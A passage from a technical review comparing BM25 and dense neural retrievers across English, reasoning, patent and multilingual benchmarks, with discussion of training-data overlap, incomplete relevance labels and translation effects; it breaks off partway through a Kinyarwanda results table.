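The choice of BM25 software matters even more. The scores in the table come from Anserini, a standard research toolkit. The Python library rank_bm25 scored lower on all seven collections, with 0.459 on TREC-COVID against Anserini's 0.656. With that library as the baseline, BM25 would lose all 35 comparisons, including those against the small 2021 encoder. Results from the same toolkit can also differ between papers. On ArguAna, Thakur and colleagues reported 0.315 for Anserini's BM25, while Chauhan and Agarwal got 0.414 with the same two constants.

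The seven collections do not include Touché-2020 or BioASQ, where BM25 had some of its clearest wins in 2021. The table is therefore good evidence that dense retrievers have improved a lot outside web search, but not that they now beat BM25 on all of BEIR.

### Whether the tests are still zero-shot

Seven of BEIR's 18 collections have a public training set, including FiQA, NFCorpus and SciFact from the table above. A retriever trained on FiQA's 14,166 labelled pairs may be very good at financial questions, but its FiQA score no longer shows how well it would handle an unfamiliar subject.

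Developers have a good reason to use such data. In *ZEROGR*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2025) combined the training sets of public retrieval datasets into a collection of 41 million query-document pairs from 69 tasks. They found that retrieval on new tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. To measure this, they had to divide MAIR, another broad benchmark, into tasks that their training data covered and tasks that it did not. A published "zero-shot" average may include both kinds of task.

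The main public leaderboard for embedding models, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), tries to track overlap between models' training data and its own datasets. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a record of the datasets each model trained on, which the leaderboard uses to calculate a zero-shot score. The record can list individual parts of a dataset, such as the test portion of ArguAna in the documentation's sample entry. However, the maintainers can only record the overlap they know about.

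*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) looked for memorisation by changing the test texts and measuring how far models' scores fell. It compared cases where a model had known training overlap with a dataset to cases where it had none. If models had memorised the original wording, scores should have fallen more in the cases with overlap. On the English datasets, the average drop in those cases was 0.49 points smaller.

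This is evidence against simple memorisation but not against a more general advantage, because a model that has practised on financial questions will still be better at them on a reworded test. Both groups could also contain overlap that developers never disclosed.

In the BEIR table, Qwen3 scores highest of the five encoders on FiQA, ArguAna, SciDocs and TREC-COVID. Of these four datasets, only FiQA has a public BEIR training set. SciFact and NFCorpus also have one, but Qwen3 trails all three BGE models on SciFact and two of them on NFCorpus. Training on BEIR's own labelled pairs therefore probably doesn't explain most of Qwen3's lead, although the model may have trained on similar data from elsewhere.

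Private test sets would give a clearer answer, because developers cannot train on them. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a retrieval benchmark that combines public and private datasets for this purpose. A model that does much better on the public datasets has probably overfitted to them. The leaderboard page, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, lists 30 tasks in 22 languages from fields such as law, finance and healthcare. According to the page, the maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private results, so readers cannot compare public and private scores there.

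### Questions that need reasoning

Harder benchmarks also test how far the newer retrievers generalise. BRIGHT has 1,384 queries in 12 groups, drawn from subjects such as biology, economics, programming and mathematics. *QReason* (2026) explains that the link between a query and its gold document is often implicit. For example, the gold document for a mathematics problem may state a theorem that the problem never mentions. BRIGHT therefore tests an unfamiliar kind of relevance more than unfamiliar vocabulary.

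General-purpose dense retrievers have little or no advantage over BM25 here. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) gives scores for three of them, including an 8-billion-parameter relative of the Qwen3 model that scored very well on TREC-COVID. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) gives scores for BM25 and several retrievers trained for reasoning-heavy search. The scores below are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

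| System | Type | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | General dense retriever | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General dense retriever | 14.0 |
| BM25 | Lexical | 14.5 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | General dense retriever | 16.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Dense, trained for reasoning | 24.4 |
| RaDeR (7B) | Dense, trained for reasoning | 25.5 |
| Best 4B retriever | Dense, trained for reasoning | 28.9 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B with GPT-4 | Dense, with queries expanded by a language model | 32.1 |
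| AURA | Dense, reasons before searching when useful | 34.7 |
| RARG+ | Search agent | 53.4 |

The last few systems do much more than a single search. AURA, from *Learning When to Think* (2026), writes out some reasoning about the query before turning it into a vector. RARG+, from *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), is an agent that runs on GPT-5.4-mini and searches repeatedly. Its score is evidence that current systems can find many of these documents, but it is not comparable with a first-stage retriever's. The scores come from papers with different training data and test procedures, so small differences in score mean little.

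The BRIGHT average covers very different tasks. BM25 scores 27.2 on earth science questions but only 4.9 on finding relevant theorems, while the best 4-billion-parameter retriever scores 43.7 and 37.3, respectively. The gap is about twice as large on theorems (32.4 points) as on earth science (16.5 points), so someone who tested only earth science would underestimate BM25's disadvantage on theorems.

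Developers now build retrievers specifically for BRIGHT, so it has the same problem as BEIR. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) notes that the developers of an earlier retriever tuned its maximum query length separately for each group of queries. The paper's own evaluation used nearly the same length for every group, and added a newer benchmark of queries about stance, intent and irony to test the retriever on unfamiliar data.

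### A test on patents

Professional collections can be even harder. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) compared 22 systems, including BM25 and three late-interaction models, on 113,148 patents for assistive technology such as wheelchairs and hearing aids. All the text was in English, some of it translated.

Citations serve as the relevance labels. Each query is a patent, and its gold documents are the other patents in the collection that it cites. There are 46,069 queries, with a median of one gold document each. The labels are incomplete because two very similar patents may not cite each other. The best system, the dense retriever Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.197 when it searched the titles, abstracts and claims.

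The study's "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" results do not refer to the retriever's training data. Yousefiramandi and Cooney gave each patent a broad category, such as mobility or vision. A citation is in-domain if both patents have the same category, as when one wheelchair patent cites another. It is out-of-domain if the categories differ, as when a wheelchair patent cites a device for blind people. (One sentence in their results instead describes the out-of-domain patents as lying outside the training data, which would make no sense for BM25.)

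The table gives average nDCG@10 over six versions of the patent text.

| System | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.188 | 0.082 | 56% |
| patembed-base (trained on patents) | 0.165 | 0.070 | 57% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.164 | 0.066 | 60% |
| BM25 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 63% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.144 | 0.052 | 64% |
| AnswerAI-ColBERT-small | 0.133 | 0.048 | 64% |

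Yousefiramandi and Cooney put the drop at 55–65% for all models. On DAPFAM, a second patent collection that covers a wider range of technology, the drop was about 90%.

BM25 has no training domain, yet its performance drops about as much as that of the dense retrievers, so poor transfer from training data can't be the whole explanation. Patents from different categories presumably share fewer words and subjects, which makes the citations between them harder for any method to find.

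The scoring may also widen the gap. There were 42,771 queries with in-domain gold documents and 7,501 with out-of-domain ones. Together these exceed the total number of queries, so at least 4,203 queries had both. For those queries, a good retriever may fill its top ten with cited patents from the query's own category. Unless the scoring removes these correct results, they count as misses in the out-of-domain result.

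Adding BM25 to a dense retriever raised overall scores but did not close the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores. Yousefiramandi and Cooney combined BM25 with each of the five best dense retrievers by score interpolation, a weighted average of the two sets of scores. All five improved. Octen-8B gained the most, rising from 0.181 to 0.196, while Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B gained only 0.002 and its gap stayed at 0.106. This is unsurprising because BM25 also scores lower out of domain.

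Fine-tuning on labelled data from the assistive-technology patents had mixed results. One method, which taught models to match a patent's abstract with its first claim, improved three of four models on the original collection. But five of the eight combinations of model and training method did worse on DAPFAM, another patent collection, than the same model without fine-tuning. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's score fell from 0.536 to 0.485 with the method that used the most kinds of training pairs.

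Two of BEIR's most encouraging findings did not hold for patents. All three late-interaction models averaged below BM25, even though the study ran BM25 with the rank_bm25 library, which had produced weak results on BEIR. Two general-purpose rerankers, applied to the best dense retriever's results, lowered its score from 0.197 to 0.174 and 0.130. Both could read only the first 512 tokens of each query-document pair, which is short for patents, and neither had been trained on patent citations.

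### Choosing a retriever for a new collection

A benchmark average is a reasonable way to pick retrievers to try. If one retriever beats another on most of a varied set of collections, it will probably do so on a new collection too. The patent study gives some support for this, since the four dense models it tested on two collections ranked in the same order on both. The comparison with BM25 was less stable. BM25 narrowly beat BGE-M3 on the assistive-technology patents (0.144 to 0.141) but lost to it on DAPFAM (0.421 to 0.457).

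An average is much less useful for predicting how large the difference will be. Qwen3's lead over BM25 is 0.03 on SciFact and 0.24 on TREC-COVID, although both contain scientific papers. Someone with a new collection of medical papers could not tell from these results how large a lead to expect.

An average score also doesn't show which settings to use. The recommended query instruction helped the BGE models on TREC-COVID, but Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that the recommended prefixes lowered Octen-8B's score on patents by 11%. A user who copies the settings from a leaderboard may get a noticeably worse retriever than one who tries two or three alternatives.

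Testing on the new collection itself is more reliable. Tom Aarsen, who helped create RTEB, calls this the ideal for anyone who has the data: "If you can, though: use your own tests" (InfoQ, 2025). The labelling problem on TREC-COVID suggests that, for a fair test, annotators should judge the top results of both BM25 and the dense retrievers without knowing which system returned each one.

Such a test can be fairly small if the difference between retrievers is large. If the gap between two retrievers' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across queries, the average gap over 100 queries has a margin of error of about 0.06. So 100 queries are enough to detect a lead like Qwen3's 0.23 on FiQA, but detecting its 0.03 lead on SciFact would take at least 300.

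## Benchmark results across languages

Much as on BEIR, the first multilingual dense retrievers lost to BM25 in many languages, mostly those with small Wikipedias, while current ones beat it in all 18 languages of the main benchmark. The scores are good for comparing retrievers within one language, but the collections differ too much between languages for the scores to reliably measure how much worse search is in Swahili than in English.

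### How researchers built the main collections

*Mr. TyDi* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adapts TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset in 11 languages. TyDi QA's annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that those characters did not answer. They then looked for the answer in the top Wikipedia article that Google returned. In Mr. TyDi, the retriever searches the whole Wikipedia in the question's language, but the labels still come from that one article. Most questions therefore have only one gold passage, and a correct passage from any other article counts as a miss.

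Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2023) expanded this into *MIRACL*, which covers 18 languages. They hired 31 native speakers, who wrote new questions and judged about 726,000 question-passage pairs in over 10,000 hours of work. For each question, the annotators judged the top ten passages from a combination of BM25, a dense retriever and a late-interaction retriever. Other native speakers rechecked a sample and agreed with the labels more than 80% of the time. Both collections test only same-language search.

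NeuCLIR, the collection of Chinese, Persian and Russian news, also tests cross-lingual search. Its queries describe broad topics instead of asking for a single fact. Bilingual annotators read each document in its original language and judged it as if they were gathering material for a report. A document gets three points if its information belongs in the report's opening paragraph and one point if it belongs elsewhere. *NeuCLIRBench* combines three years of these queries, with 250,128 judgments. The annotators judged at least the top 20 documents from every system that research teams submitted, so NeuCLIRBench should have far fewer unjudged relevant documents than MIRACL.

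CIRAL tests cross-lingual search in languages with much less text, pairing English queries with news passages in Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba. The multilingual version of MTEB is the broadest of these benchmarks, with more than 250 languages, but most of its tasks test skills other than retrieval, such as classifying texts and matching sentences with their translations. A model's overall average may therefore not reflect how well it searches.

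### MIRACL then and now

The standard early baseline was mDPR, a dense retriever that starts from a multilingual model and trains on English question-passage pairs. On Mr. TyDi, it scored lower than BM25 in ten of the 11 languages, all except English. Its mean reciprocal rank over the top 100 results averaged 0.167, compared with 0.321 for BM25. In Swahili, it scored 0.073, compared with 0.389 for BM25.

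On MIRACL, a version of mDPR trained on MS MARCO was more competitive. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' scores for this model, BM25, and a hybrid that averages the two methods' normalized scores. The last three columns show scores for current dense encoders, taken from *Milco*. All scores are nDCG@10, and the languages are ordered from the smallest Wikipedia to the largest.

| Language | Passages (millions) | BM25 | mDPR | Hybrid | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | BGE-M3 |
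|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 0.05 | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.374 | 0.740 | 0.845 | 0.818 |
| Swahili | 0.13 | 0.383 | 0.299 | 0.446 | 0.486 | 0.722 | 0.787 |
| Bengali | 0.30 | 0.508 | 0.443 | 0.654 | 0.663 | 0.783 | 0.800 |
| Hindi | 0.51 | 0.458 | 0.383 | 0.616 | 0.513 | 0.631 | 0.595 |
| Telugu | 0.52 | 0.494 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.772 | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| Thai | 0.54 | 0.484 | 0.358 | 0.599 | 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.826 |
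| Indonesian | 1.4 | 0.449 | 0.272 | 0.443 | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Korean | 1.5 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.601 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| Finnish | 1.9 | 0.551 | 0.472 | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| Arabic | 2.1 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.673 | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| Persian | 2.2 | 0.333 | 0.480 | 0.594 | 0.527 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Chinese | 4.9 | 0.180 | 0.512 | 0.526 | 0.583 | 0.633 | 0.627 |
| Japanese | 7.0 | 0.369 | 0.439 | 0.576 | 0.633 | 0.743 | 0.728 |
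| Russian | 9.5 | 0.334 | 0.407 | 0.532 | 0.597 | 0.735 | 0.701 |
| Spanish | 10.4 | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.641 | 0.542 | 0.596 | 0.561 |
| French | 14.6 | 0.183 | 0.435 | 0.523 | 0.544 | 0.610 | 0.583 |
| German | 15.9 | 0.226 | 0.490 | 0.565 | 0.529 | 0.605 | 0.567 |
| English | 32.9 | 0.351 | 0.394 | 0.549 | 0.515 | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| **Average** | | 0.385 | 0.418 | 0.566 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.692 |
| **Lowest** | | 0.180 | 0.272 | 0.374 | 0.486 | 0.561 | 0.561 |

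BM25 beat mDPR in the seven languages with the smallest Wikipedias and in Finnish. The two tied in Korean, and mDPR won in the nine languages with the largest Wikipedias. This fits the scarce-text explanation, since the multilingual model behind mDPR was trained on Wikipedia. The hybrid beat both methods in every language except Indonesian and Yoruba, because BM25 and mDPR often find different passages.

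Whether BM25 or mDPR scored higher on average depended on which languages were included. BM25 averages 0.438 and mDPR 0.396 on the 11 languages from Mr. TyDi, but mDPR leads by 0.453 to 0.301 on the seven that MIRACL added, which include Chinese, French, German and Spanish. *Enhancing Model Performance in Multilingual Information Retrieval with Comprehensive Data Engineering Techniques* (2023), a competition entry, also reports BM25 ahead, by 0.449 to 0.398, on a MIRACL test set that contains only the 11 Mr. TyDi languages.

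The three current encoders beat BM25 in every language. The smallest lead is 0.055, for Qwen3-0.6B in Hindi. The choice of encoder matters much more in some languages than in others. BGE-M3 and Qwen3-0.6B are about the same size, but BGE-M3 leads by 0.054 in English and by 0.301 in Swahili. The larger Qwen3 model makes up most of that difference.

Some of these scores may not be zero-shot, since MIRACL has public training questions in every language except German and Yoruba. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned mDPR on the Swahili training questions, its Swahili score rose from 0.299 to 0.644.

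As on BEIR, the BM25 baseline varies between papers. *Milco* lists 0.077 for Spanish, compared with 0.319 in the original paper, and 0.561 for Yoruba, compared with 0.406. The original paper used Lucene's word-splitting and stemming rules for each language that had them. The most likely reason for these differences is that *Milco* split the text differently. All three encoders beat the higher of the two BM25 scores in each language.

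### Why Yoruba scores higher than English

Qwen3-8B scores highest on MIRACL in Yoruba, at 0.845, compared with only 0.598 in English. The model is very unlikely to understand Yoruba better than English. The Yoruba collection has 49,000 passages and the English one has 32.9 million, so a relevant English passage has to outrank hundreds of times as many wrong ones. The questions also differ, because annotators wrote them separately in each language.

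*AfrIFact* (2026) is a benchmark for retrieval and fact-checking in ten African languages. On one of its health tests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.582 in English but averaged 0.318 in the African languages, with its lowest scores in Hausa (0.208) and Yoruba (0.234). The African average was also about 55% of the English score in the benchmark's other health settings, including some where the English score was as low as 0.21.

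The tasks are too different to compare the two Yoruba scores directly, but a strong result on MIRACL does not mean that Yoruba search works well for health questions.

### Searching across languages and scripts

*What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compares BM25 with five multilingual encoders on samples from three datasets. CLIRMatrix uses Wikipedia titles as queries and covers eight languages. mMARCO contains machine translations of MS MARCO, and the study used 14 languages. The Large-Scale dataset pairs English queries with documents in 26 other languages.

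The table gives the percentage of searches that returned the relevant document in the top 100, first for the original documents and then for English versions of them.

| Encoder | CLIRMatrix | mMARCO | Large-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | 82.6 / 84.7 | 88.6 / 92.2 | 98.3 / 93.9 |
| Multilingual-E5 | 48.3 / 19.5 | 77.5 / 94.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 |
| LaBSE | 21.4 / 19.0 | 65.2 / 69.6 | 93.5 / 86.9 |
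| mmBERT | 6.0 / 4.2 | 12.1 / 10.2 | 30.3 / 34.9 |
| XLM-R | 1.0 / 0.9 | 1.6 / 1.9 | 4.3 / 6.9 |

The collections contain only about 7,000 to 26,000 documents. A random choice of 100 documents would succeed about 1.1% of the time on CLIRMatrix and 1.3% on mMARCO, so XLM-R, which is not trained for retrieval, scores close to chance on both. Fine-tuning it on labelled query-document pairs raised its scores on the original documents to 21.2% on CLIRMatrix, 77.1% on mMARCO and 96.0% on Large-Scale. Covering 100 languages is therefore not enough to make a model a usable retriever.

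Goworek and colleagues conclude that translating the documents does little for dense retrieval. Nomic's results fit that conclusion, but Multilingual-E5's do not, since it lost 29 points on CLIRMatrix and gained 17 on mMARCO. The mMARCO gain is not a fair test of translation, because the "translated" documents are the English originals from which the other versions were made.

Without translation, BM25 works much better when the query and document languages share a script. In the Large-Scale dataset, it ranked the relevant document in the top ten for 76.3% of English queries over Spanish documents, presumably because names and many other words look alike, but for only 7.1% of English queries over Chinese documents. The best dense system on CLIRMatrix ranked the relevant document in the top 100 for 96.2% of English-Spanish queries and 94.6% of English-Chinese ones. Its lowest result was 79.6%,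 for Arabic queries over Russian documents.

Goworek and colleagues also report that dense retrieval easily beats BM25 with translation. Part of the average gap on CLIRMatrix and mMARCO arises because they translated the documents into English but not the queries, so an Arabic query still had to match English words. They argue that real systems cannot count on translating queries quickly and accurately. The comparison is fairer for English queries, which are in the same language as the translated documents. Translation helped BM25 substantially on these queries, but dense retrieval still beat it, including on the Large-Scale dataset, where every query is in English.

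Their reranking results call for even more caution. When BM25's top 100 did not include the relevant document, they inserted it at rank 100 before running the reranker. One reranker then placed the relevant document in the top ten for 91% of English-Chinese queries on mMARCO, compared with 0% for BM25 alone. In actual use, a reranker that relied on BM25 for its candidates would almost never have received that document.

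According to the paper, the gains over BM25 are largest for low-resource languages and for pairs with different scripts. The evidence is much stronger for scripts, because the four language pairs it examines most closely involve only English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, all of which have plenty of text. Good dense retrievers also still do better when the two languages are related. The correlation between Nomic's scores and how closely two languages are related was 0.74, 0.71 and 0.47 on the three datasets, compared with 0.64, 0.55 and 0.51 for BM25.

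### English queries over Chinese, Persian and Russian news

Teams in the 2026 WSDM Cup, a competition at the Web Search and Data Mining conference, used English queries to search about 10 million news articles, of which 4.6 million were in Russian, 3.1 million in Chinese and 2.2 million in Persian. They had to rank results from all three languages in a single list.

*WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (Hao and Wang, 2026) lists some of the organisers' baselines. BM25 scored 0.349 on nDCG@20, just behind the dense retrievers Arctic-Embed (0.352) and JinaV3 (0.355) and ahead of Qwen3-0.6B (0.309). BM25's score looks too high for a method that matches words, since English query words rarely occur in Persian text.

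The explanation is that BM25 searched documents machine-translated into English, while the dense retrievers searched the originals. *NeuCLIRBench* gives the same scores for all of these baselines and labels the BM25 run as using translated documents. It also tested the dense retrievers on the translations, so the effect of this difference is easy to see.

| System | Same-language search | English queries, one language at a time | English queries, all three languages | English queries, all documents in English |
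|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.397 | 0.429 (translated) | 0.349 (translated) | 0.349 |
| E5-large | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.205 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.449 | 0.422 | 0.309 | 0.408 |
| Arctic-Embed | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.352 | 0.414 |
| JinaV3 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.355 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.423 | 0.429 |

The first two columns are averages over Chinese, Persian and Russian. With every document in English, Qwen3-0.6B, Arctic-Embed and JinaV3 beat BM25 by 0.05 to 0.07. They lose most or all of that lead on the original documents, where they have to match English queries with three other languages and rank all three fairly against one another. BM25 had neither problem because of translation. Qwen3-8B does almost as well on the originals, and when it searches one language at a time, it does slightly better with English queries than with native-language ones.

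The choice of queries may also have raised BM25's scores a little. For many NeuCLIR queries, the writers checked BM25's top 25 or 30 results and kept the query only if at least one was relevant. The benchmark therefore probably has too few queries on which BM25 fails completely.

BM25's good result depends on good translation. The translation models were trained on 26 million to 194 million sentence pairs per language, far more than most low-resource languages have, so the same method could do much worse in Burmese.

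Hao and Wang's own system also worked entirely on the English translations. For each query, a language model wrote a short imaginary news article, and the system added 30 of its most frequent new words to the query. On the development queries, this raised BM25's score from 0.331 to 0.402. Reordering BM25's results with a dense retriever instead, without the extra words, raised the score from 0.331 to 0.498.

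The full system, with a reranker at the end, scored 0.403 on the test queries. The paper's table compares it only with baselines that scored lower. Qwen3-8B on its own reached 0.423, and *NeuCLIRBench*'s combination of three retrievers reached 0.468.

### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

Unjudged passages are a serious problem in MIRACL. In Spanish, the old hybrid of BM25 and mDPR scores 0.641, compared with 0.596 for Qwen3-8B and 0.561 for BGE-M3. The hybrid may have a real advantage, but the labels favour it heavily because annotators judged only ten passages per Spanish question, and these were chosen with the help of both of the hybrid's components.

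NeuCLIR has the same problem to a lesser degree. In same-language search, annotators had judged all of BM25's top 20 results but only about 69% of E5-large's. Some of BM25's lead over E5-large may therefore come from missing labels. Annotators had judged about 95% of Qwen3-8B's top 20, so its score is more reliable than E5-large's.

Translated test sets can make search look easier than it is. Jang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B had an nDCG@20 of 0.96 on Belebele and 0.95 on XQuAD, which both consist of translated passages, but 0.55 on NeuCLIR's 2023 news queries. BGE-M3 scored 0.84, 0.90 and 0.40 on the same three sets. The translated sets are also much smaller, so translation can't account for the whole difference.

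Translated questions may also be ones that few speakers of the language would ask. In the Mr. TyDi paper, for example, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a question about the cast of *The Bridge on the River Kwai* is less likely to be asked in Swahili than in English or Thai.

Mr. TyDi and MIRACL avoid translation but contain only Wikipedia. They can't show how a retriever handles clinic guidelines or farmers' questions. MIRACL also leaves out questions for which annotators found no relevant passage. One was a Yoruba question about the size of a tennis court, which is perfectly reasonable but which the Yoruba Wikipedia apparently does not answer. Real users of a small collection will run into this often. (A later dataset, NoMIRACL, keeps such questions.)

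A retriever's average score across languages can hide very poor results in one of them. On NeuCLIR's same-language test, the dense retriever RepLlama averages 0.280 over four languages, including English, but scores 0.110 in Persian. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports an even larger gap on a version of MIRACL that uses images of Wikipedia pages instead of text. Its three models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 in Swahili but between 0.16 and 0.23 in Telugu. Telugu is among the languages where current encoders do best on ordinary text, so a good score on text does not guarantee a good score on scanned documents.

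Most languages have no benchmark. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and even the multilingual MTEB covers only about 4% of them. The untested languages are probably harder on average than the tested ones, because a benchmark needs annotators and a reasonable amount of text.

### Which conclusions hold up

The best current encoders beat BM25 at same-language search in the languages tested. Qwen3-8B leads BM25 by at least 0.11 in every MIRACL language and by 0.12 to 0.17 on NeuCLIR news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Missing labels cannot easily explain this lead, because BM25 helped choose the passages that annotators judged, so any gaps should favor BM25.

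The large differences between encoders in Swahili are also fairly reliable, since all the encoders were tested on the same passages and labels. Some of the difference may come from training on MIRACL's own questions, but an English score is still not a safe basis for choosing a Swahili retriever.

For cross-lingual search, BM25 with good translation can match mid-sized dense retrievers, though not Qwen3-8B.

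The benchmarks don't support any single figure for how much worse search is in low-resource languages. Yoruba scores far above English on MIRACL but less than half as high as English on AfrIFact.

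## Controlled studies in single languages

MIRACL's collections differ too much to show how much of a low score comes from the language. Studies of one language avoid this by keeping the documents and questions fixed while changing the retriever, its training, the text or the settings. Training on labelled pairs in the language gives large gains, although part of the gain comes from training on the kind of query used in the test. Poor text preparation or a wrong setting can lower scores by more than the difference between BM25 and a dense retriever.

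### Amharic retrievers on one benchmark

Amharic has over 58 million speakers but few labelled search queries. Alemneh and colleagues collected 68,000 query-passage pairs from the Amharic Wikipedia, a question-answering dataset and two news collections. They held out a tenth of the pairs and used them to test BM25, five multilingual encoders and their own Amharic models.

| Retriever | Trained on Amharic pairs | Parameters | Recall@10 | MRR@10 |
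|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | – | 0.789 | 0.612 |
| EmbeddingGemma | No | 300M | 0.621 | 0.448 |
| GTE | No | 305M | 0.755 | 0.557 |
| Harrier | No | 270M | 0.753 | 0.576 |
| Multilingual-E5 | No | 560M | 0.791 | 0.603 |
| Snowflake Arctic | No | 568M | 0.848 | 0.653 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Yes | 300M | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Harrier | Yes | 270M | 0.903 | 0.760 |
| Amharic SPLADE | Yes | 110M | 0.906 | 0.754 |
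| Amharic dense | Yes | 110M | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| Amharic ColBERT | Yes | 110M | 0.930 | 0.803 |

BM25 had a higher MRR@10 than four of the five multilingual encoders used zero-shot. The fifth, Snowflake Arctic, beat BM25 by only 0.041. All the models trained on Amharic pairs did better than both BM25 and Snowflake Arctic.

Alemneh and colleagues say that the best zero-shot encoder "underperforms" the Amharic ColBERT by 23%, but its score of 0.653 is only about 19% below the ColBERT's 0.803. The 23% is the ColBERT's lead as a share of the encoder's lower score.

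The news queries are headlines, and the article under each headline is its only gold passage. Journalists write headlines to fit the article, so a headline probably shares more names and unusual words with it than a reader's question would, which should help BM25. A retriever also gets no credit for finding another report of the same event. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing retrievers than for predicting how often an Amharic speaker would find an answer.

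### How far multilingual models can catch up

Training on the Amharic pairs raised EmbeddingGemma's MRR@10 by 0.270 and Harrier's by 0.184. Alemneh and colleagues emphasise that both still trailed the Amharic ColBERT. However, about two thirds of Harrier's remaining gap of 0.043 seems to come from late interaction. The Amharic dense model, which like Harrier has one vector per passage, was only 0.014 ahead of it. (Reranking that dense model's top 50 with an Amharic cross-encoder gave the best result in the study, 0.830.)

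The study also left Snowflake Arctic, its best zero-shot encoder, out of the fine-tuning. The same three researchers, Mekonnen, Alemneh and de Rijke, had fine-tuned it a year earlier on about 45,000 news headlines and articles. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) reports that its MRR@10 rose from 0.659 to 0.827, compared with 0.775 for their Amharic dense model and 0.843 for their Amharic ColBERT. Its Recall@10 was slightly higher than ColBERT's, at 0.942 against 0.939. A multilingual model can therefore get very close to the best Amharic one, though this one had five times as many parameters.

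This result also suggests that the tokenizer is not the main obstacle. Snowflake Arctic splits an Amharic word into 2.35 pieces on average, compared with 1.46 for the Amharic dense model, and fine-tuning does not change that. After fine-tuning, it still performed much better than the Amharic model. Its size may have compensated for the extra splitting, so the tokenizer could matter more in a small model.

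Mekonnen and colleagues give the tokenizer more weight. Their most extreme case is gte-modernbert-base, which splits each Amharic word into 13.8 pieces on average and scored an MRR@10 of 0.019. But that model is mainly for English, so it would probably have failed with any tokenizer.

An Amharic tokenizer and Amharic pretraining were not enough on their own, and retrieval training made a large difference even between two models built for Amharic. The 2025 Amharic dense model, trained only on news pairs, scored 0.657 on the broader 2026 benchmark, about the same as Snowflake Arctic, which had no Amharic training. The 2026 model is the same size but was trained on pairs from more sources, with negatives selected in advance, and it scored 0.774.

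Even the better models miss some distinctions that matter for a grounded answer. For the query "Was the planned protest not held?", one of the 2025 models gave a high rank to a passage that said the protest had been held.

### What the training pairs teach

Work on three Nigerian languages suggests that when a model is trained and tested on headlines, much of its improvement comes from getting better at matching headlines with articles, rather than from getting better at the language.

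Omotoso, Shopeju and colleagues (2025), in *Improving BGE-M3 Multilingual Dense Embeddings for Nigerian Low Resource Languages*, fine-tuned BGE-M3 on Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa articles, mostly news, with headlines or sub-topics as queries. They also used a language model to translate about 45,000 of the queries into English. Their main test used held-out documents from Wura, a collection that also supplied some of the training data. They then tested the model on MIRACL's Yoruba questions, which people wrote for Wikipedia passages.

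| Test | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|
| Wura, Yoruba | 0.785 | 0.920 |
| Wura, Igbo | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Wura, Hausa | 0.858 | 0.923 |
| Wura, English queries | 0.738 | 0.862 |
| MIRACL, Yoruba | 0.595 | 0.600 |

The training raised Yoruba MRR by 0.135 on Wura but by only 0.004 on MIRACL. If the model had mainly learned Yoruba, it should have improved substantially on both.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on Yoruba data alone raised the model's score from 0.823 to 0.937 in Yoruba, from 0.850 to 0.905 in Igbo, and from 0.882 to 0.912 in Hausa. Hausa belongs to a different language family from Yoruba, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, and the model had probably become better at the task itself.

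That is useful to anyone whose users search by headline. For other users, the Amharic gains should be treated with the same caution, because those models were also trained and tested on similar pairs. A fairer test would use questions from Amharic speakers who had not seen the passages.

Adding a language also changes the rest of the training mix. *LëtzCross* (2026), a benchmark of Luxembourgish document pages, compared three training mixes: French alone; English, French and German; and those three plus Luxembourgish. The last mix gave the best Luxembourgish results. But the mixes differed in how much data they had per language, so the Luxembourgish examples may not explain all of the improvement.

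When Omotoso and colleagues trained the Yoruba model further on Igbo and then on Hausa, its Yoruba score fell from 0.937 to 0.912. They therefore trained their main model on all the languages at once rather than one after another.

### The same questions in Kinyarwanda and English

A more direct way to measure how much a language hurts retrieval is to translate both the questions and the documents into English and run the same retriever again. Nzeyimana and Rubungo (2025) did this in *KinyaColBERT* with farming guides from Rwanda's agriculture board, which they divided into 1,025 topics. Five annotators with a background in agriculture read each topic and dictated questions that a farmer might ask. Google Translate produced the English version.

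The table gives MRR@10 for retrievers that had not trained on these questions. There were 329 test questions and 196 development questions.

| Retriever | Test, Kinyarwanda | Test, English | Development, Kinyarwanda | Development, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v3 | 0.242 | 0.762 | 0.225 | 0.552 |
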